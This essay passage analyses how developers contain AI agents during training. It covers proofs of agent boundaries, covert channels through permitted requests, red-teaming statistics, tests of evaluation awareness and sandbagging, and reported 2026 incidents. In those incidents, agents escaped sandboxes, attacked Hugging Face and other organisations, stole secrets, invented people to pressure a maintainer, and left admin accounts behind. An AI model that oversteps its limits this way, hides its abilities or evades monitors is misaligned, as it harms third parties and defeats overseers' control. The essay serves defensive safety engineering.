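Permitted requests can also carry information. If the allow-list had 1,000 packages, each choice of package could convey up to about 10 bits, so ten requests could encode a random twelve-character password. Anyone outside who could see the store's downloads might then be able to read the password. This channel works like the bill in Lampson's example, and every request complies with the policy.

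Moon and Varshney call the missing condition *effect exclusivity*. Every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the typed interface and correspond to an event in the proof. Without this condition, the theorem applies only to the framework, not the whole deployed system. The proof can't establish the condition, so engineers have to do so by other means. They could disconnect the store from the outside and stock it in advance, or extend the proof to cover the store and treat its downloads as events.

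Restricting credentials is another way to support the assumption. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a design in which only the component that carries out approved actions holds the credentials for them, so an agent that bypassed the component would have no credentials to log in with. The guarantee also includes an explicit error term for the chance that the record of actions is incomplete. The design does not solve the problem of a package store that needs credentials for its own work.

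Coding agents present a further difficulty, because a model that practises programming has to run programs. A single action type, Run(program), could hide almost any effect. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with such a general command, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that command. Their method therefore works best for agents with a narrow set of actions, which most coding agents don't have.

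Developers could instead put the verified boundary around a whole virtual machine. The model could then take any action inside the machine, and the typed interface would cover only the machine's connections to the package store and the grader. Effect exclusivity would depend on the hypervisor, so a proof such as AWS's would be directly useful. Moon and Varshney class ordinary sandboxing as offering only empirical guarantees, which rest on tests. That is fair for most of the products they list, but slightly too harsh as a general rule now that part of a commercial hypervisor has a proof.

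Another option is to observe what each command does before its effects become permanent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs every command in a temporary layer over the file system and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file or send data. It translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action. It makes the changes permanent and sends network requests only if a policy permits every action.

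In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copying transferred the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. A simple allow-list of commands would treat the two uploads alike.

On two sets of coding-agent tasks, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, meaning that the system could trace every action. The perfect score therefore doesn't cover background services and databases, although Tether can detect and block contact with them. Tether also blocked 2.3% of the harmless attempts in one set and 5.0% in the other. At the higher rate, it would block about 1,000 harmless attempts in the invented run of 20,000 repair tasks, with one attempt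 per task.

Sistla and colleagues proved properties of Tether's policy in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. Tether still depends on the kernel, the tracing software and the translation of system calls into actions being correct. Attacks on the kernel are explicitly out of scope, so Tether needs another barrier underneath it to contain a model that is good at finding kernel flaws.

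### Checking for one kind of mistake

Full proofs take so much work that engineers often only show that a piece of code lacks one particular kind of mistake. They can do this with an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions and can often prove that none exist.

Arithmetic overflow is a good example. A 32-bit number cannot exceed 2³² − 1, and anything larger wraps round and starts again from 0. Suppose a program reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each. If *n* is large enough, the multiplication wraps round, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, used a solver called Z3 to look for values that cause this, and it found *n* = 572,662,302. If the program first rejects any *n* above 2²⁸ − 1, the largest possible result is

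$$16\,(2^{28} - 1) = 2^{32} - 16 < 2^{32}$$

and the solver confirmed that no overflow could occur.

Blain proposes using COBALT, a tool built on this method, to check sandbox code before developers put a model inside. The proposal was prompted by an exercise in April 2026 in which Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, got out of a sandbox after staff had told it to try. Anthropic has not published the cause. Blain acknowledges this early in the preprint, and argues only that COBALT would have been expected to find the flaw if it was an overflow of a kind the tool covers. But in the section on future work, Blain treats an overflow as the known cause, although there is no public evidence for that.

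The results are also somewhat overstated. Blain counts four case studies as acknowledged by the teams responsible for the software. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed and fixed a flaw, though no security impact was confirmed, and the Eclipse team acknowledged a report about its messaging software Mosquitto. The two reports to NASA are listed only as filed.

The underlying method is sound, but it works on small extracts of code. It can therefore flag an overflow even when checks elsewhere in the program prevent it, and it can pass an extract from a program that has other flaws elsewhere. Blain had no access to the Mythos sandbox's code and gives no false-alarm rate for large programs. Solver checks can remove ordinary mistakes from a barrier with little effort, but they cannot show that the barrier holds, because a sandbox with no overflows may still give a model the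 wrong permissions.

### What a boundary rule cannot express

Moon and Varshney's method covers only properties that can be stated in terms of actions, their details, events and the state of the system. It doesn't cover honesty, or the absence of manipulation or dangerous instructions in a permitted answer, because these depend on what the text means. In the three-action example, the first Submit(patch) is permitted whether the patch repairs the program or adds a hidden flaw to it, because the event is the same in both cases.

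A developer could add a content filter and prove that the framework releases only text that the filter approves. This proof would be useful, but it would guarantee only that the framework uses the filter, which could still misclassify text.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed specifying harm itself, an approach they called *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a mathematical model of how an AI system's outputs affect the world (a world model), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. Containment verification is close to a special case in which the world model stops at the containment boundary. Stopping there makes the proof feasible but prevents it from covering what a patch does after someone installs it. Nobody yet has a world model good enough to prove that an arbitrary piece of text will do no harm.

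### Whether containment is uncomputable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The argument starts from the *halting problem*, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide this for every program and input.

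Suppose a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), could always decide whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. We could then write a program that runs some program *T* on input *I* and, once *T* stops, does something harmful. This program causes harm only if *T* stops, so Harm could be used to decide whether *T* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can decide this for every *T* and *I*, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input.

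The mathematics is correct, but it may have little relevance to real barriers. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, objects in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to assess particular programs rather than every possible one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle all mathematical statements. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that confining a powerful AI is unlikely to succeed, also points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result holds only for arbitrary programs.

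The assumption about running any program was meant to answer this objection. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs. This reply is weak for coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs.

A better reply is that restricting a program's effects doesn't require predicting the program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise letting it act. A barrier can be much cruder, because it may block harmless actions too. Checking whether a package name is on a list of two is easy, however complicated the computation that produced the name. The impossibility proof relies on this cruder kind of containment, because it assumes that *T* is isolated from the outside world and so running it cannot itself hurt anyone.

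Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach the similar conclusion that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model will always give acceptable outputs. But developers can put a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output, between the model and the world, and replace rejected outputs with a safe default. For this to work, each output has to arrive in finite time, which a time limit can ensure, and someone has to be able to write the judge. A judge that checks outputs against an allow-list is simple to write, but one that decides whether an output will harm people runs into the original undecidability problem.

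Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, which would not include a superintelligence. That is a reasonable objection to verifying the superintelligence itself, but Moon and Varshney verify the framework around the model, an ordinary program that its developers can make as restricted as they like.

The impossibility result therefore shows that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. It gives no reason to think that a model could reach the internet from a machine with no route to it. Alfonseca and colleagues have themselves narrowed their claim somewhat. The abstract of an earlier version (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called containment impossible, while the abstract published five years later says this only of "total" containment. The published version also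 allows for approximate solutions, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

A developer can restrict a system's effects exactly, but the permitted effects may still be harmful. A patch that leaves the boundary could do harm when someone runs it, so the developer again has to determine what a program will do. People can often tell whether a short patch is harmful by reading it, but no automatic check can be right about every possible patch.

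## Testing the boundary with the models it must hold

A proof assumes that its trusted base is correct, and most barriers in a research cluster have no proof at all. Developers have to test whatever is unproved by *red-teaming*, deliberately attacking a safeguard to find its weaknesses. Human experts can do this, but developers increasingly use models because the barriers have to contain models.

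### Why a weak attacker proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed under other conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes capability tests as establishing a lower bound on what a model can do. Similarly, a successful attack on a barrier proves that the barrier has a flaw, but a failed attack may mean only that the attacker was too weak.

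That possibility is hard to dismiss when models improve quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra meets this definition, and calls for safeguards both against the model's own unauthorised actions and against misuse by people.

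Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. Suppose a barrier has ten flaws, each about as hard to exploit as an easy task. Sol would find one or two of them in one attempt at each. Engineers would fix those and might feel reassured, but Astra would then find about five more.

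OpenAI uses its own models to attack its boundaries, as it did in the tests that exposed weaknesses in its virtual machines and connected services. It is also investing in automation so that models can do this continuously. Continuous testing suits a research cluster because thousands of researchers keep changing it, so a test from last month may have covered a set-up that no longer exists.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used such models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A developer could use a benchmark like this to check that a model is good at escaping sandboxes before treating its failure to escape the developer's own sandbox as evidence that the sandbox is secure.

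### Testing for a model that does not exist yet

The best model available to attack the barriers is usually weaker than the model a training run is expected to produce. Developers can't wait for an equally capable attacker, because creating one would take a similar run behind barriers that nobody has tested against a model that capable.

As a partial solution, OpenAI advises repeatedly attacking sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeters "using checkpoints from frontier training runs, subject to a safety analysis", as quoted in the Indian Express. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. The developer could train for a while, save a copy, have it attack the boundary, fix any weaknesses it finds and then resume training. The attacker would then be one training interval behind the model being trained, rather than a whole generation.

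If a ten-week training run stops for a three-day test of the boundary at the end of each of its first nine weeks, the tests add 27 days. The developer can avoid the stops by testing while training continues, but by the time the results arrive, the model may be more capable than the version that attacked the boundary.

The safety analysis is necessary because the exercise asks a model to do what the boundary is meant to prevent. It makes sense to run the exercise in a separate copy of the environment, with another barrier around it and nothing valuable inside. Engineers should also keep records of successful attacks out of the training data, because a model trained on them might learn how to escape.

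A checkpoint may also be an unreliable attacker. OpenAI found that Astra could *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in evaluations, without the monitors detecting it. Astra had been instructed to do this, so the finding doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But if a checkpoint found a flaw in the barrier and didn't report it, the test results would look the same as if it had found nothing. The evidence for the barrier would then depend on the model's honesty, which a barrier is supposed to make unnecessary. Using human attackers and other developers' models reduces this dependence, although they may be less capable than the checkpoint.

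### How many clean trials a run would need

Suppose the attacker is both capable and honest. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in one trial, and suppose that *n* independent trials produce no breach. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

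After 300 clean trials, for example, the breach rate could still be as high as 1%.

A training run consists of many *episodes*, each of them one attempt at a practice task and one opportunity for a breach. Over *N* episodes, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a run of one million episodes, keeping this chance below 10% requires

$$p < \frac{-\ln 0.9}{10^6} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$$

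or about 1 in 10 million. Dividing 3 by this rate gives some 28 million clean trials. The number depends heavily on how much risk the developer accepts:

| Accepted chance of any breach in one million episodes | Highest tolerable breach rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1.4 million | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 9.5 million | 28 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

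Ruling out a breach chance above 10% over a whole run always takes about 28 times as many test trials as the run has episodes, or about 570,000 for the hypothetical run of 20,000 repair attempts. If the test had just as many trials as the run has episodes, finding no breaches would only rule out a breach chance above 95%.

At two hours per trial on 10,000 machines, 28 million trials would take almost eight months. The run itself would take just over eight days on the same machines. If a trial found a breach, engineers would repair the flaw and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different boundary.

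Deliberate attacks can reduce the number of trials needed. If an attack were 1,000 times as likely to cause a breach as an ordinary episode, 28,000 attacks without a breach would be as informative as 28 million ordinary trials without one. Much of the statistical value of red-teaming comes from this multiplier, but nobody knows how large it is for undiscovered flaws. It may also shrink during a training run if the model's ordinary behaviour becomes more like an attack.

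### Why real trials are not independent

Copies of one model tend to try the same things when they get the same task, so the thousandth trial usually adds less than the first. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have correlation *ρ*, then *n* trials are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, 28 million trials are worth roughly 2.5 million.

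The breach rate can also change during training. If a breach leads to a higher score, training makes the model more likely to repeat it, so breaches may suddenly become frequent after a long period without any. Tests that keep the model fixed can't detect this change.

Agents may also pass on what they find. OpenAI sampled Sol's reasoning on very hard hacking problems, and in 43% of the sample Sol speculated about other agents and possible contact with them. Astra did so in under 4% of cases and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. That is a large improvement, but a million such episodes would still contain about 2,000 attempts.

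In another test, OpenAI planted a simulated message board whose instructions encouraged agents to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. A run is no longer an independent trial once the agent has read other agents' messages, even if it ignores the bad advice.

### AISI's test on the open internet

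Agents helped one another during an AISI test in July 2026. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a routine comparison of two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which agents attempt attacks. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet that targeted real people and organisations.

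| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

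AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no sandbox failed. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also arranged for the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to be off. OpenAI adds that the task prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had therefore left part of the operating boundary unstated, and it had no barrier to enforce the boundary on the open internet.

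The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The missing barrier supports his view, and AISI had reported a week earlier that it found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Even so, the institute had not expected behaviour this extensive or severe. Mistakes in the tasks also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

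The rate of 10 runs in 122 was measured with the classifiers off and internet access on, so it doesn't estimate how often a released model attacks strangers. It is probably more informative about research conditions, because a developer can hardly train a model on hacking tasks while a filter blocks hacking. But a training run without internet access would have removed the route that these actions took.

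The small numbers also limit comparisons between models. The five models with no breaches had only 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a breach rate of nearly 7%. Sol's observed rate was about 3%, so the table doesn't show that the five are safer than Sol. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox in any of the 122 runs. If the runs had been independent, the upper limit on the rate of such attempts would be about 2.5%. The lack of attempts is even weaker evidence about the strength of the sandbox, because an agent that already has internet access has little reason to look for a way out.

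### The same kind of attack in a simulation

AISI then built a test in which such an attack could harm nobody. The agent faces a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generate the response to every command, so there is no real network to attack. In the results OpenAI published, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

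On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra made these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. But clearer rules cut its 12% breach rate thirtyfold, so 12% should not be treated as Astra's natural rate.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did better than its predecessor. In one, the company chose extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets, which the models had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result comes from only two planted services and doesn't establish that it would respect other limits. The warning is justified, because Astra went out of bounds more often than its predecessor in AISI's simulated hacking exercise. A developer that ran only the planted-target test would have seen no attacks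 by Astra and missed this problem.

Both tests measure how often a model tries something forbidden, not whether a barrier holds. That frequency determines how many attempts a barrier has to withstand. Suppose, pessimistically, that every episode in a run of one million were like AISI's simulation. At a rate of 12%, the barrier would face 120,000 forbidden attempts, and each could have at most about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of success to keep the chance of any breach below 10%. At 0.4%, it would face 4,000 attempts, and the tolerable chance of success for each would rise to about 1 in 38,000. On these figures, clear rules help as much as an extra barrier that stops 29 attempts out of 30, and they require almost no resources.

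Instructions still can't replace the barrier. In AISI's simulation, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If a step needs a person's approval, the software has to block it until a person answers.

### How often Astra recognised a test

Astra often considered that AISI's simulation might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But a model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

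The more familiar worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. The most direct evidence on Astra comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Across six test environments, Apollo counted how often the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI also measured this in a simulation of its employees' coding work that used 54,218 past tasks.

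| Test | Model and setting | Share of samples with written signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's environments | Astra, maximum reasoning | 50.6% |
| Apollo's environments | Astra, extra-high reasoning | 41.1% |
| Apollo's environments | GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Astra | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | Sol | 2.8% |

The real coding sessions behind OpenAI's simulation came from several models and had a rate of 0.76%. The simulation therefore probably didn't fully hide that it was a test, though it did so much better than Apollo's environments. All these figures count only what the model wrote, so they would miss cases where it recognised a test without saying so. A model that does mention a test might also behave no differently because of it.

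Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Rodriguez (2026) said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. This overstates Apollo's conclusion, which was only about what its own tests showed. Her figure for how often Astra recognised that it was being tested, "around half the time", also fits only Apollo's tests at the higher settings. In coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test, OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But Rodriguez is right about the underlying problem, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down, and this comparison can't rule that out.

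Clean trials are also less informative if the model recognises them as tests. If it recognised half of them and always behaved well in those, only the other half would be informative, and the developer would need about 56 million trials instead of 28 million. The developer could need far more if the model tended to recognise exactly those trials in which a breach was possible.

Hiding a test from the model is difficult. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. OpenAI's guidelines, as The Indian Express reports them, advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for that rate.

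When engineers openly tell a model to attack a barrier, it matters less whether the model recognizes the test, because they are measuring what it can do. The model may still sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but the result doesn't depend on it mistaking an exercise for real work. Open attacks are therefore the better test of a barrier, but engineers still need disguised tests to find out what a model would try unprompted.

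### How much margin to demand

A clean result from red-teaming shows that particular attackers, with limited time and computing, found no way through one version of the boundary. It provides no evidence about services they didn't test and only weak evidence about a stronger attacker. Even a billion clean trials with today's model can't rule out a flaw that is beyond its abilities, and next month's model could exploit that flaw on its first attempt.

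Engineers can test how well the attackers find flaws by planting known ones in a copy of the environment. If the attackers find all 20 of 20 planted flaws, engineers can be 95% confident that the attackers' chance of finding a flaw of that kind is at least 86%. If they find only 12, their failure to find any other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Even a perfect score applies only to the kinds of flaw that engineers thought to plant, and a sandbagging model could report those and conceal others.

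To account for the model in training being stronger than today's attacker, testers can give the attacker advantages that the model won't have. These can include the source code, a map of the network, a starting point inside the outer barrier, or much more computing power. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a red team that uses too little may make a barrier look stronger than it is.

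The jump from Sol to Astra gives a sensible minimum for the advantage. Testers could have helped Sol until its success on Irregular's easy tasks rose from 14% to about 63%, then used the assisted model as a stand-in for Astra. Nobody knows how closely such a stand-in would resemble Astra, but a developer could check afterwards by comparing the flaws each found. Before a new run starts, the boundary should hold against an attacker at least one generation ahead, and further ahead if earlier stand-ins missed a lot. If checkpoints attack the boundary every week, the advantage needs to cover only the progress the model could make before the next test is complete, plus some allowance for error.

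The margin also determines when the approval should lapse. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. A developer can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what score will end the approval. For instance, if the assisted attacker scored 63%, the developer could stop the run for a new test once a checkpoint reached 50% without help.

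## Noticing a breach and stopping the run

Even a demanding test can miss a weakness in the boundary, so a developer also has to notice a breach during the run and stop the run before it does serious harm. In most breaches that came to light in 2026, the developer noticed only days or weeks later.

### The breaches and their causes

OpenAI assumed that its models would stay inside their sandbox during the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. But a service shared by many workloads had a flaw unknown to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, as ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents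 took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic then checked its own hacking evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. It had believed the models were in a sandbox, but the blogger thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication had left the test environment open to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. At first the models thought the companies were part of the exercise. One stopped when it realised that its target was real. In the other two cases the hacking continued, and it included uploading a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times.

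OpenAI's breach of 20 September also came from a misconfiguration. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitors detected this attempt, but OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of those cases. Mediafax's Romanian report, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, says this was partly because requests that had got out were sometimes judged not to have done so when the agent received no answer.

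Other agents apparently had internet access from the start. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had bypassed access restrictions, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The site also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company was reviewing how its agents had used internet access during training and testing.

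Agents also went beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. This did no obvious harm but was still a breach. The only limits on the agents in these cases seem to have been their instructions and the websites' own access controls, with no barrier from OpenAI in between.

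| Case | Kind of failure | Time until the developer noticed | Who noticed first | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Unknown software flaw in a shared service | About 12 days after the first outside connection | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Misconfiguration that left the internet open | Not until a later review | Anthropic | Three companies hacked |
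| Medicare portal, June | Apparently no barrier between agent and website | 54 days | OpenAI, in a review | Access to non-public files, but to no individual's personal data |
| US government websites, summer | Apparently no barrier between agent and website | Not public | OpenAI, while the evaluator Transluce separately reported a failed hacking attempt | No sign that non-public information leaked |
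| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Misconfiguration of the network | 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | Questions sent to an outside chatbot |

Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The public record probably understates the number of breaches, because it includes only those that somebody noticed. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about agents that got past security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and that its review will take several months. Late discovery also leaves victims exposed for longer. OpenAI identified the Medicare case on 11 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

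### Warnings before the July breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research environment. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service with administrator rights. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The incident response leaders did not yet know how extensively the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

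Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. A plausible reason they didn't is that hacking looks normal during a hacking test, so responders can easily dismiss an alert as part of the exercise.

A written operating boundary would have made the decision easier. The one for the invented program-repair run forbids any contact between two attempts, so a responder only needs to establish whether the agents exchanged messages. Without a written boundary, the responder has to judge whether the messages look worrying, which is much harder in the middle of the night.

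The alert that finally led responders to act came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but they did not begin stopping the evaluation runs until 17:37, more than five hours later. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a store that OpenAI used for passwords and keys. Some were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### The timing condition

Monitoring prevents a harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

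Here *t*(detect) is the time from the start of the breach to an alert, *t*(decide) is the time from the alert to an instruction to stop, and *t*(stop) is the time from the instruction until the system has stopped. *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the breach to the first irreversible damage.

In August, OpenAI set targets for the first two times. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and to rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the alert. In November, it announced a stop control called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a job can produce model output for at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop it. The three limits add up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

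| Scenario | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August targets with the stop control | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | About 1 h 1 min |
| 20 September, as it happened | 15 min | About 2 h 33 min for deciding and stopping together | | About 2 h 48 min |
| 20 September, with the 30-minute limit met and the stop control in place | 15 min | 30 min | 35 s | About 46 min |
| 20 September, with an immediate automatic stop | 15 min | 0 | 35 s | About 16 min |

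Business Today reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone needed to stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule had been in place for a month by then.

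OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would shorten the hour by only about 1%. Faster decisions would save far more time. A monitoring system can itself send a stop instruction to Control Room, so a developer could stop a job first and let people decide afterwards whether to restart it. This would cause more interruptions from false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how many false alerts have led to interventions, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many interruptions to expect. The company has not published independent tests of the control either.

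The targets also leave out part of the detection time. OpenAI's first 30 minutes start when its monitoring system flags the activity, but harm can begin as soon as the agent acts. If the monitors take two hours to flag a series of ordinary-looking commands as a breach, the response can take three hours and still meet every target. In July, the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not running on the evaluations. The Decoder also reports that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, and if an agent can do that, the detection time has no upper limit.

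### What the stop control leaves running

Control Room stops a job by cutting off its access to the model's output. Every research job in which agents act needs an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. OpenAI put the check in that software because its research programs change too often to host a critical safeguard. If Control Room fails, it denies every request, which is the safer default but could halt a lot of legitimate work.

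CIOL points out that a job may continue running after it loses access to the model. Suppose an agent has started an ordinary program that copies files to another machine. The program no longer needs the model, so cutting off the model's output would not necessarily stop the copying. In such cases, *t*(stop) has to include the time it takes to end the program or disconnect the machine, which the 35-second figure doesn't cover.

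Agents can also leave accounts and other material behind. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A day earlier, agents from a different internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in a shared store. Stopping one job would not have prevented this. After a serious breach, engineers may need to stop every run that shares a service with the affected one and check what the agents changed.

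### Harms that happen within minutes

The one-hour response in OpenAI's targets is fast enough to prevent some harms. The agents took more than 30 hours after leaving their sandbox to break into Hugging Face, so a one-hour response would have come at least 29 hours before the break-in. It would also have prevented the theft of the 956 secrets. A 30-minute decision and the stop control would have ended the agents' output by about 12:34 on 19 July, roughly two hours before the theft.

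Leaks happen much faster. On 11 July, the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems reached the agents three minutes after they had put the necessary file in place. Another 26 minutes later, working credentials were on the agents' shared message board. If monitoring had first detected the agents when they put the file in place, a response that took an hour would have come too late to prevent either event. Even the 15-minute detection of September would have come too late to prevent the first.

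Whether a leak can be reversed depends on what leaked. A company can change a stolen password, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. But nobody can change a patient's medical history or make strangers forget private code they have seen. Similarly, removing the malicious package in Anthropic's case from the internet would not have removed it from the machines that had already downloaded it.

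A developer who cannot respond to a breach any faster can try to slow the harm by limiting how quickly data can leave. Suppose a one-terabyte file, such as a copy of a large model, sits behind a connection that carries 100 megabytes per second. An intruder could copy more than a third of it in 61 minutes. If engineers limited the connection to 10 kilobytes per second, copying the whole file would take about three years. A password would still get through in a fraction of a second, so engineers have to keep short secrets out of the agent's reach altogether.

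Monitoring can make up for a weak barrier only when there is time to stop the breach. It can reasonably be the main defence against an attack that takes an agent many hours. But a developer needs a barrier that prevents leaks that take seconds, because even a perfect monitor would detect them only after the secret had gone.

### The replay of the July incident

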